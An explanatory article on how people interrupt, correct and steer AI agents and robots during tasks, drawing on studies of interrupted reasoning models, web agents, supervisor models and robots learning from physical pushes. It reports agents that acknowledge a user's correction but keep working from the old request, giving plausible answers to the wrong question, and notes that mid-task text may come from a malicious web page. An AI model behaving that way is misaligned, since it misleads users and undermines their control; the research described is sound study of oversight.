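# Human steering of machine decisions: intervention, context awareness, sensemaking and the reasoning gap

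## What it means to steer a machine's decision

A person steers a machine's decision by changing the course of the machine's work while it is under way, without taking over. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to avoid the bridge does much the same thing. The machines discussed here are AI systems that go through many steps between a request and a result, such as programs that write software or book travel, robots, and driverless cars. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with vehicles and industrial plants. It now concerns far more people because the language models behind chatbots can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

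### Models, agents and policies

A language model is a large neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the text before it, up to a limit called the context window. The window holds instructions, earlier messages, fetched web pages and the model's own output. A person's message adds text to the window without changing the network itself, and it works only as far as the network's next predictions depend on it. If the window fills up and the oldest text drops out, the message can be lost too.

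Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, such as a comparison of flight times. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on it, so it is an obvious place to intervene. However, the written reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool might be a search engine, a browser or a payment form. The model writes a request to use a tool, a surrounding program carries out the request and pastes the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. A person can add text at each turn of this loop. If a message arrives while the model is writing, the program has to either hold the message or cut the writing short.

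Robots usually run on a policy, a rule for picking the next action. It is typically a trained network that takes in current sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs the next movement, often many times a second. Some policies also accept instructions in words. Many don't, so a person has to steer them with a joystick, a hand on the robot's arm, or a new target position. These policies have no reasoning trace to read or edit.

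### One decision, taken apart

Suppose a traveller in London asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for under £400 so she can attend a conference that opens at ten on Tuesday morning. The decision process has five parts, and she can change something at each.

| Part of the process | In the trip | What the traveller can change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the conference on time for under £400 | Raise the limit, or make a night's sleep count for more than the price |
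| Inputs | Fares, her calendar, the conference programme | Tell the agent about an airline strike, or send a revised programme |
| Intermediate reasoning | A flight that lands at 9:10 leaves enough time | Point out that the venue is 40 minutes from the airport, before any passport queue |
| Proposed action | Buy a seat on the Tuesday morning flight | Refuse it, amend it or pick another |
| Execution | Fill in the form and pay | Halt before the payment, or take over the browser |

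Several of these interventions could put her on a Monday evening flight, but the agent would act differently after each. If she only refuses the Tuesday flight, the agent still assumes that 50 minutes is enough and may well suggest another airline's flight that lands at 9:15. Correcting the assumption rules out all such flights and probably improves the journey home too. Changing the goal has wider effects, including on the choice of hotel, but they are harder to foresee. For example, a traveller who says that sleep matters more than money may get a very expensive hotel.

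Intervening early is difficult in practice because the person has to find the mistake. Anyone can see that a flight is at the wrong time, but seeing that a bad estimate of the journey from the airport led to it takes some access to the reasoning. Product design doesn't always help with this. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a system designed to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo or that create a commitment. It lists what the user should check first: the website and recipient, the details of the item or reservation, any change in price or account, and the proposed action. These checks are sensible, but the traveller could find everything in order and still miss the opening of her conference.

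Execution differs from the other parts of a decision because it changes the world outside the computer. Once the agent has paid for the ticket, a person can no longer steer that purchase, and getting a refund is a new task. In practice, the parts also repeat on a smaller scale. Every search the agent runs is a small action with reasons behind it, so "before execution" can mean before the payment or before the next click.

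### Where steering begins and ends

An opening instruction starts a decision process, whereas steering needs one already under way. An opening instruction can include a condition, such as a traveller's "if fares go above £400, look at Porto instead". The condition may take effect in the middle of the search, but it is still part of the instruction because she had to foresee the case to write it, while steering covers the cases she didn't foresee.

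Approval is a person's permission for an action that the machine has proposed. The machine determines when to ask and how to word the question, and the person answers yes or no. Commercial agents tend to offer approval alongside less restricted kinds of control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a system that requests permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt, take over or stop at any point. A single reply can both approve and steer, as in "Yes, but an aisle seat", and a program that checks only for the yes will miss the instruction about the seat.

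Approval can also become outdated before an agent acts on it. Skift, a travel-industry news site, described a demonstration in which Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, found a restaurant table and the user told it to go ahead. Operator then asked for a final confirmation, and somebody else took the slot before the user gave it. The agent suggested other times, which seems right because the user had agreed only to one table at one time. But asking for confirmation can also make the user miss something that is available only briefly.

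An override replaces the machine's decision with a human one, as when a traveller names a flight and tells the agent to book it. Taking control of the machine does not by itself override its decision. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the agent pauses when a site requires a login and prompts the user to take control of the browser. A user who only types a password and hands the browser back has decided nothing about the trip. If she also clicks on the Monday flight, she overrides the agent's choice of flight. She also steers the rest of the trip, because the hotel booking now has to start a night earlier. Whether her click counts as an override or as steering depends on whether the decision in question is the flight or the whole trip.

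Stopping a process is also an intervention, but stopping alone doesn't give it a new direction. A partial stop, such as "Stop looking at hotels, I'm staying with a friend," is harder to classify because it ends one line of work and redirects the whole process.

Retraining changes the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so it affects every later use. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Agents that keep notes between tasks make this distinction less clear. Suppose a traveller corrects an agent, which saves "prefers to arrive the night before" to a file and loads that file at the start of every later job. The agent will behave differently in those jobs even though its weights are the same. The old correction is probably best described as a new input. The traveller can open the file and delete the note, which she could not do with a weight.

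### From supervisor to teammate

In engineering, this idea goes back to Thomas Sheridan of MIT and supervisory control, in which a human operator gives a computer occasional instructions and receives information from it, while the computer controls the machine from moment to moment. The arrangement suits distant machines because a slow radio link makes a joystick nearly useless but only slows a supervisor down. Sheridan's supervisor plans the work, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary and learns from the experience. Intervention depends heavily on the monitoring and diagnosis that come before it.

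In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level six the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven the computer acts and then reports to the person.

A single scale is crude because a system might gather information entirely by itself and still leave the choice to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. These correspond fairly well to the inputs, reasoning, proposed action and execution of the Lisbon trip. None of them corresponds to the goal, which is reasonable for an airliner or a power station, where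 everyone knows what the machine is for, but less so for an agent whose user is still working out what she wants. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work coordinating with the machine.

A level of automation describes how a person and a machine share the work, but it gives little guidance on what should happen when someone wants to change something partway through. One response was to let the level vary while the system runs, under names such as adjustable autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) had long experience building such systems. They reported in *Coactive Design* that the main challenge was identifying what to adjust and when, which was harder because it was difficult to predict how a change would affect everything else.

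Their more basic objection was that dividing up tasks misses the work that people and machines do jointly. Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog supplies the navigation, which creates a new need to control where the dog leads. Delegating to software creates the same kind of need. A traveller needs a way to steer her flight booking only when software books it for her.

Related research on mixed-initiative interaction considered how either the person or the machine might start an exchange. Eric Horvitz treated the machine's choice to do so as a calculation of expected costs and benefits. An early robot by Terrence Fong, which Johnson and colleagues treat as one of the best existing models of collaboration, could ask its operator questions as it navigated. It could ask for help with perception ("Are these rocks?") or with a judgement ("Can I drive through?"). If no answer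 came in time, the robot decided for itself. The operator could thus contribute to a decision before the robot had settled on an action, and the robot didn't have to stand still if the operator was busy.

Johnson and colleagues drew three requirements for a machine teammate from this background. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, available to the others. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on it when they plan their own actions. Directability means being able to direct others and take direction from them, through suggestions and warnings as well as commands. The Lisbon agent is observable if the traveller can see that it has allowed 50 minutes to reach the venue, predictable if she knows it won't pay without asking, and directable if her remark about the passport queue changes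 the search.

An agent can meet one of these demands and fail another. If it provides a detailed log but no way to respond, it offers observability without directability. Directability without observability is arguably more dangerous, because a person can then give orders without knowing what they will disrupt. Johnson and colleagues point to a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, had questions about why it had made certain decisions, and had no authority over the actions that only it could perform. These problems closely match the three demands, though the match is a later interpretation because the field study used other terms.

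Johnson and colleagues call for sufficient observability, predictability and directability, and warn that too much information can do as much harm as too little. If an agent reported every page it opened, the traveller would have trouble finding the one estimate they needed. The requirements also apply to the human partner. For example, it helps an agent to know whether anyone is at the screen before it asks a question.

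### Longer tasks

The question has become more pressing because agents can now carry out much longer pieces of work. The length of that work is usually measured by the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's estimated chance of success is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the time horizon of the best models at the time at around 50 minutes. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 METR added a notice to that page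 saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

As METR explains, a time horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Each doubling of the horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the machines hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth since early 2025 has been above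 that range, so the finding mostly means that earlier growth represented less progress than it appeared to.

The more important limitation for steering is that METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check and requirements that don't change partway through. Agents need people least on tasks like these, and METR has found that they do worse on messier ones. A horizon of many hours is therefore good evidence that an agent can do a lot on its own, but much weaker evidence that it will produce what a user wants when the user is still working that out.

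Records of actual use show people leaving agents alone for shorter periods, at least as of early 2026, when Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code. The newsletter Latent Space quotes the study's finding that the median turn, the stretch of work between one human input and the next, lasted about 45 seconds. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest turns ran past forty minutes, though Anthropic saw them shorten somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggested this might be because its user base was growing rapidly and people were returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

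In the same study, new users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time. Experienced users did so far more often, but they also interrupted the agent almost twice as often as new users did. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with steering, though some of the extra interruptions may come from giving the agent harder tasks.

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups, already used by some developers, in which a coordinating program continuously assigns jobs from a queue to several agents and a person steps in only when something fails. He calls this "management by exception". Writers on autonomous weapons raised the question of whether such a limited role still counts as control, using the term "meaningful human control". Someone who joins a long task after a failure also has to work out what several agents have done, and on what assumptions,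 before giving any of them a useful instruction.

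## Interruption: changing a task that is already under way

While the agent is searching for flights to Lisbon, the traveller remembers that the passport queue can take half an hour and types this into the chat box. Whether her message changes the booking depends on when the program that runs the agent passes it to the language model, and on how the model handles a message that conflicts with work already done. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often handle such messages badly, and that training can make them better at it.

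### Stop, queue or steer

The program can stop the agent, queue the message until the agent finishes the current task, or steer the agent by passing the message on while the task continues.

Stopping a task is simple, but it can leave unfinished work behind. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding assistant in which a stop signal also cancels a command that is already running, but any files the agent has edited stay edited. The assistant therefore runs each task on its own branch, a separate line of changes to the code, so a user can discard unfinished work without affecting the rest.

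Queueing suits messages that don't affect the current task, such as "Please find a restaurant near the hotel as well." It doesn't work for the remark about the passport queue, because the agent will have bought the ticket before it gets the message.

To steer a running task, the program adds the new message to the end of the task's history before it calls the model again. If a fare search is running when the traveller presses enter, the program holds her message until the search finishes, then sends the model the results and the message together. The wait is usually short, but it could be many minutes if the agent has started a long software test.

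A person's message can arrive after the model has proposed an action but before the program has carried it out. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each proposed action at this point. If it finds a serious problem, it discards the action, adds advice to the history and asks the model again. If the problem is mild, it lets the action run and adds the advice afterwards. A program that handles messages from people faces the same choice. Suppose the model has just proposed paying for the Tuesday flight when the traveller writes to ask for a different one. If the program makes the payment before adding the message, it buys the wrong ticket. Holding the action back seems clearly right for payments, though it would waste time for most searches.

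When a long task fills the context window, Sen's assistant has the model write a chronological summary of what it has done and why, then clears the window and continues from the summary. A remark the user made two hours earlier can affect the rest of the task only if the summary includes it.

### Cutting into the reasoning

Some models reason for minutes before they produce anything else. A user who spots a mistake in the first few lines of a reasoning trace may want to interrupt immediately rather than wait for the next call. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such interruptions.

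Normally a model M takes a question q and produces a reasoning trace r followed by an answer a. Wu and colleagues first let the model finish, to find out how long its trace was. They then cut the trace at a fraction X of its length, inserted some interrupting text i, and had the model continue from there:

M(q) → first part of r, up to X

M(q, first part of r, i) → rest of the reasoning, new answer

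If a trace is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word-pieces that a model writes), X = 0.3 means that the model is interrupted after its first 3,000 tokens and keeps them. The quantity of interest is A(X), the probability that the new answer is correct given a cut at X and the inserted text. The cuts ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The questions came from GSM8K and MATH-500, two sets of school-level and harder mathematics problems; the AIME mathematics competition; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The main results cover three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

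A hard interrupt ends the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. Answers were mostly more accurate when the model had done more of its reasoning before the interrupt. But the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On the harder problems, an early interrupt sometimes made the final answer up to ten times longer than usual, so a user who demands an immediate answer can still wait quite a while. In one programming answer, the model filled the code comments with a long argument about when a road is part of every shortest route, including the line "I'm stuck." Requiring a fixed format made answers to mathematics problems shorter but less accurate, and did little for code because the model could still reason in the comments.

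A soft interrupt asks the model to hurry but lets it continue. This worked well on easy problems, but on harder ones some models dropped their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. They counted a case as panic if the model ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

One of their examples shows that a model asked to hurry can make a mistake even when it has little reasoning left to do. A player picks four numbers from one to ten, and a lottery then draws four. Matching at least two wins a prize, and matching all four wins the grand prize. The task is to find the chance that she won the grand prize given that she won something, write it as a fraction m/n, and give m + n. GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. Only one of them wins the grand prize, so the fraction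 is 1/115 and the answer is 116. The model was double-checking its count when it was asked to hurry. It stopped checking, restated the right numbers, wrongly simplified them to 1/105 and answered 106.

GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of AIME attempts when the request came at X = 0.3, but in under 5% when it came at X = 0.9. In one comparison, the larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B model, in 52.8% of cases versus 30.7%.

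### New information in the middle of a thought

Update-driven interrupts, which change the problem itself, are closest to what the traveller is doing. Wu and colleagues built them by altering a standard problem and then sending a message that restored it. For example, a triangle problem began with two sides of length 10, and the update changed them to 8. The model had to use the update to get the right answer, though it could have remembered the original problem from its training. To check for this, the researchers gave the models the altered problems without the updates, and almost none of the replies matched the original answers.

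Late updates reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60%. A common failure was what the researchers call self-doubt. In one programming problem, a jury scores each band from 0 to y, and the update corrected the range to 1 to y. The model returned to the original statement, noted the conflict, and kept going back and forth between the two versions, even though its opening instructions were to use any updates that might arrive. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates at X = 0.3, though GPT-OSS showed very little of it. GPT-5 labelled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50.

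Self-doubt isn't always a fault, because a sentence that appears mid-task and claims to change the task could come from a malicious web page. The model needs a way to tell the user's messages from everything else, and tags around the text evidently weren't enough for these models.

Wu and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss simply by adding a few sentences after the update, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and now needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only narrowed it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3 remained especially fragile. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. Putting the update in a new user message, as a chat program would, worked slightly worse than inserting it in the reasoning with these extra sentences. Waiting for the end of a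 paragraph before interrupting made no real difference.

When the update does work, it takes less reasoning than starting again. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS with the extra sentences never used more than 110% of the reasoning of an uninterrupted run, while abandoning a run at X = 0.9 and restarting would take about 190%.

In these experiments, an outsider must be able to read, cut and extend the model's reasoning, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow. Wu and colleagues worked around this by switching off the built-in reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and having it write its reasoning in its visible answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was also much weaker in this form, so the result is poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Outsiders can still interrupt a closed model between its actions, because their own program assembles the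 history. But if the model ignores the message, they can't read its full reasoning to see whether it doubted the message or lost track of it.

### Interrupting an agent on the web

An agent that has already acted on a web page has a further problem, because the page now reflects the old request. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks on online shopping, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a shop's management system and a map. Each request was rewritten so that the user would have to change it partway through. The change could be an addition, which supplies a missing detail, a revision, which corrects a wrong one, or a retraction, which removes a requirement the user no longer wants.

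They ran each agent on the initial request to see how many actions it took. Then they replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. For each number of actions k, they measured the share of tasks the agent completed within k actions of the interruption. Success rose quickly until about ten actions after the message and then levelled off, so on tasks like these an agent that is still struggling after ten actions probably won't recover, and the user might do better to stop it.

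The results for additions follow. The last column gives the average amount of extra text an agent wrote in tasks it failed both with and without the message.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Extra tokens when both runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 351 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 1,128 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 2,624 |
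| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 304 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 36 |

All six models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do. The pattern in how much work the agents did may hold for longer. When Opus turned a failure into a success, it took about two fewer actions than in the run without the message, and wrote slightly less. The large increases came in tasks that failed. Haiku wrote 2,624 extra tokens on tasks that it failed with or without the message, compared with an average of 3,896 for a whole run without interruption. Occasionally a message made things worse. Sonnet failed four tasks that it had completed without the message, and took almost 22 extra actions on average.

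Revisions were the clearest test, because agents that never received the correction almost never succeeded. With the correction, Opus's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions. Retractions made less difference, since agents that were never told of them often completed the task anyway. That is slightly odd, because Zou and colleagues required every message to be essential to the right answer. Either some messages weren't essential, or some agents succeeded by chance.

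A map task shows what a failed recovery looks like. The user wanted to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent had entered a starting point downtown and clicked "Go" when the user added that the trip would start from Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported the difference between two times for the wrong journey. Its answer would look reasonable to a user who didn't check the map. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the routes before answering.

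Zou and colleagues also split the missing information across up to three messages. Opus went from 5% success with no messages to 21%, 36% and 42% with one, two and three. DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped improving after the second message, at about 21%. Each message gave the agent more of the information it needed for the task, so these results are not evidence that interrupting an agent more often is good for it.

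The study compares interrupted agents with agents that never got the full request, rather than with agents that had it from the start, so its figures don't separate any drop in performance caused by interruption from the ordinary difficulty of the tasks.

### Answering the old question

*STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific failure in agents that answer questions by searching. The agent finds the evidence for the user's new question but then answers the old one. The paper calls this answer-target anchoring.

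Their example begins with a user who asks which team Louis Dunbar played for. The agent searches and finds the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball team. The user then interrupts to ask how many countries that team has played in. The new question doesn't name the team, so the agent has to keep what it has found while now looking for a number instead of a team. Its next search should be something like "Harlem Globetrotters countries played in". If the agent throws away its earlier work, it can't tell which team the user means. If it is anchored to the first question, it runs the right search and retrieves a page with the number, but still replies "the Harlem Globetrotters".

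The recorded runs contain very similar mistakes. One user asked who released the album *Unapologetic*, and then which Eminem album includes vocals from that singer. An agent trained in the usual way searched for Eminem albums with Rihanna and answered "Rihanna". The agent trained by Thakur and colleagues gave the expected answer, *The Marshall Mathers LP 2*, but based it on "Love the Way You Lie", which is on a different Eminem album. The scoring covers only the final answer, so this run counted as a success.

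Search-R1, the usual training method in the comparison, rewards a model for answering a question that stays the same. The new method uses the same kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards, but it interrupts the model with follow-ups. Of the 40,000 training questions, 24,000 came with follow-ups, which arrived after a random number of searches so that the model couldn't learn to expect them at a fixed point. If the model answered before the last follow-up, the program deleted the answer and carried on. Only the answer to the final question earned the main reward.

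An optional second reward encourages the model to change direction after each interruption. A separate network turns pieces of text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let h be a piece of the model's reasoning after the interruption, n the user's messages before it, and p the same messages plus the new one. The method calculates

Δ(h) = similarity(h, p) − similarity(h, n)

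In the Globetrotters case, n is the question about Dunbar's team, and p is that question followed by the one about countries. "I need to find how many countries they have played in" should be closer to p, which makes Δ positive, while "I need to find Dunbar's team" should be closer to n, which makes Δ negative. The method averages Δ over the reasoning after the interruption, multiplies the average by a constant and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. It then adds a tenth of this to the main reward. Thakur and colleagues call it the Contrastive Context Reward.

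The table shows the share of final answers that exactly matched the correct one on their test of interrupted searches.

| Model | Search-R1 | Trained with interruptions | With the contrastive reward too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.1% | 31.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.0% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 43.0% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.0% | 43.6% | not reported |

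The training barely changed the Qwen models' scores on ordinary, uninterrupted questions. Before that, Search-R1 had raised the 7B model's score on ordinary questions from 27.3% to 44.0% but lowered its score on the interrupted test from 21.8% to 15.1%. Practice at pursuing a fixed question seems to have made this model worse at switching to a new one.

The contrastive reward is less convincing than the interruptions. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by only half a point, and several other versions of the reward lowered it. The reward also measures whether the reasoning resembles the new request, which doesn't guarantee that the answer will resemble it.

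To see how much of the difficulty comes from the interruption, Thakur and colleagues gave the models all the questions at once. Search-R1 with Qwen3-4B scored 34.3%, slightly less than when the questions arrived one by one, so a good part of the difficulty is working out which of several questions to answer, regardless of when they arrive. Even when trained on the same questions, joined together at the start, Search-R1 scored 10 to 14 points lower than the models trained with interruptions.

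The models are small, and the searches used a clean copy of Wikipedia. On about 200 human-written conversations averaging 12 turns, the new training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 3.5% to 13.9%. When GPT-5.5 graded the answers and accepted different wording, the score rose from 6.4% to 30.2%. That is a big improvement, but the agent still gets the last question wrong most of the time, so it isn't ready for practical use.

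### When the supervisor is another AI

Few people want to read every step an agent takes. In two studies from 2026, a second AI system read the steps instead, which makes it possible to test mid-run steering without relying on a person's attention.

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared having a supervisor model steer an agent during its run with two more common methods, writing a plan beforehand and reviewing the answer afterwards. Qwen3-8B supervised the weaker Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of search questions. Without a supervisor, the agent scored 42.7 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Planning raised the score to about 43.7 and steering raised it to 44.5, while review lowered it to about 41.6.

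The differences grew when the researchers trained the supervisor. They took a partly complete run, continued it several times with different interventions and several times with none, and compared the results. This taught the supervisor what to say and when it would matter. After training, planning reached about 45.9, review 44.9 and steering 49.4, with slightly less than one intervention per task. More frequent steering raised the score by as much as 17.1 points over the agent working alone, but at that rate the stronger model may be doing much of the work itself.

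An untrained supervisor could also do harm. In a team of five agents with different roles, it lowered the average score by about one point when it intervened in a quarter of the agents' turns, and by about seven points when it intervened at every handoff. In the second case, the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained supervisor raised the score in both settings.

LivePlan, a system by Liu and colleagues, supervises agents that fix software faults. Simple rules detect signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating the same command or trying to submit a fix without testing it. The system asks a stronger language model for advice only after a rule detects one of these signs. The researchers separated detection from advice because a model that has to look for problems tends to report some that don't exist.

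On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software faults, LivePlan with GPT-5.2-Codex as the adviser raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V3 from 21.8% to 34.1% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13.2% to 28.4%. With MiniMax-M3 as the adviser, MiniMax-M2.5 went from 52.5% to 58.0%. Asking for advice every five steps instead also helped, but across the three agents it broke 44 runs that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 11 for LivePlan. In one case, the agent had just opened the file containing the fault when the adviser told it to keep looking. By the time the adviser suggested a fix, the agent had decided to finish.

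Early intervention seems to matter, as it did for the reasoning models. In all 244 cases where LivePlan turned a failure into a success, the first advice came in the first third of the run.

Liu and colleagues also read through the runs that LivePlan made worse. They concluded that in nearly all of them the advice was correct and the agent failed to follow it. One run involved a fault in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. At step 14 the rules flagged MiniMax-M2.5 for spending too long reading code. The adviser correctly listed all five parts of the repair, and the agent began making them. It later decided that one of its correct changes was a mistake, reversed it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete fix.

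The agent failed to follow good advice there. But without the interruption, the same model kept reading until step 24 and then fixed the fault completely. It may have kept all five changes because of what it learned from the extra reading. If so, the advice was right but came too soon.

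## Correction: what a machine should infer from being corrected

Suppose the traveller rejects the Tuesday flight to Lisbon without giving a reason. The agent could infer that she wants to land earlier or that she dislikes the airline, and each inference would lead to a different search. A robot faces much the same problem when a person pushes on its arm. Roboticists have worked out the mathematics of this problem in some detail, which helps show how a machine can infer a reason from a correction and how it can infer the wrong one.

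### Three readings of a push

Imagine a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table. It holds the mug so high that the mug would break if it slipped, so a person sitting nearby pushes the arm down.

Most robots that work near people treat the push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves as if a spring attached it to its planned path. It gives way under her hand, which is safe. But it goes back up when she lets go, so she has to hold it down until the task is over.

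A robot can also treat the push as a one-time command. It might go limp and let her place the arm where she likes, or adjust its planned path near the point where she pushed. The mug then stays lower for a while, but if the route crosses a second table, the robot will carry the mug too high there as well.

The third option is to treat the push as evidence about what she wants. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push contains information about what the robot should be trying to do. The robot can use it to replan the rest of the task, including the second table. The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let a person turn it off, rests on the same idea.

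Treating a push on a robot's arm as evidence only makes sense if the push was deliberate and the reason for it still applies later. Someone who stumbles against the arm hasn't expressed a preference, and someone who moves it aside to reach the sugar probably wants it to give way this once and then carry on.

### From a push to a preference

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the method in full. They describe a path ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), numbers such as the cup's average height, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a path is

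C(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where θ is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A positive weight makes the robot keep that feature low. (Losey and colleagues write most of this in terms of rewards, which reverses the signs.) The person knows the true weights. The robot has only an estimate, θ̂, and it plans the path ξ_R that costs least under that estimate.

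When a person pushes the robot, it first estimates their intended path, ξ_H, by bending its own path in the direction of the push. It spreads the bend over the neighbouring points so that no single point jumps out of line.

Next, it needs to know how likely she would be to choose that path if her weights were θ. The method assumes that she tends to choose paths that are cheap by her own weights and don't take much effort to produce:

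P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(−θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The last term measures how far she moved the path, and λ sets how much she minds the effort. Turning this into a true probability requires a sum over every path she could have chosen, which takes too long while someone is holding the arm. A standard approximation replaces the sum and leaves

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(−θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

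The effort term doesn't depend on the weights, so only the difference in features matters for learning. Finally, the method adds a penalty for moving far from the current estimate, since one push shouldn't overturn everything. The robot looks for the θ that minimises

θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] + ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ − α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The robot adjusts its weights in the direction opposite to the difference between the corrected path and the planned one. If the push lowered the cup, the robot penalizes height more. The step size α controls how much the robot learns from each push. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights, and repeats the calculation for as long as the person keeps pushing.

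This simplifies a harder problem, in which the robot would track every set of weights she might have and plan for all of them. Losey and colleagues compared their update with a slower, more complete method on a simulated task small enough for both. Regret, the shortfall from ideal performance, was 0.62 for the fast update and 0.55 for the slower method, a small increase in exchange for a robot that can respond at once.

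They also deliberately kept some resistance in the arm. If the arm simply followed her hand, she couldn't feel where the robot was planning to go, so she wouldn't know whether it needed another push.

### When a push teaches too much

Suppose a robot is learning weights for two features, the cup's height and its closeness to a laptop. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 1. The calculations below omit a third feature, path length, whose fixed weight gives the robot its first plan. The planned path has features (0.5, 0.2). The person pushes the cup down and accidentally moves it slightly closer to the laptop, which changes the features to (0.2, 0.3).

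Difference: (0.2 − 0.5, 0.3 − 0.2) = (−0.3, 0.1)

New weights: (0, 0) − (−0.3, 0.1) = (0.3, −0.1)

The first weight is what she wanted because it penalizes height. The second is a mistake because it is negative, which rewards the robot for carrying coffee near the laptop. Her corrected path has a cost of 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A path at the same height with a closeness of 0.6 has a cost of 0.06 − 0.06 = 0, so the robot chooses it, although it goes much closer to the laptop than she ever moved the cup. She will have to push the robot again to undo this.

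Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that she means to change one feature at a time, and to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. Height changed by 0.3 and closeness by 0.1, so the new weights are (0.3, 0). The two low paths now score the same, and the robot will pick the shorter one. She can still correct several features during a task, as long as she corrects them at different moments.

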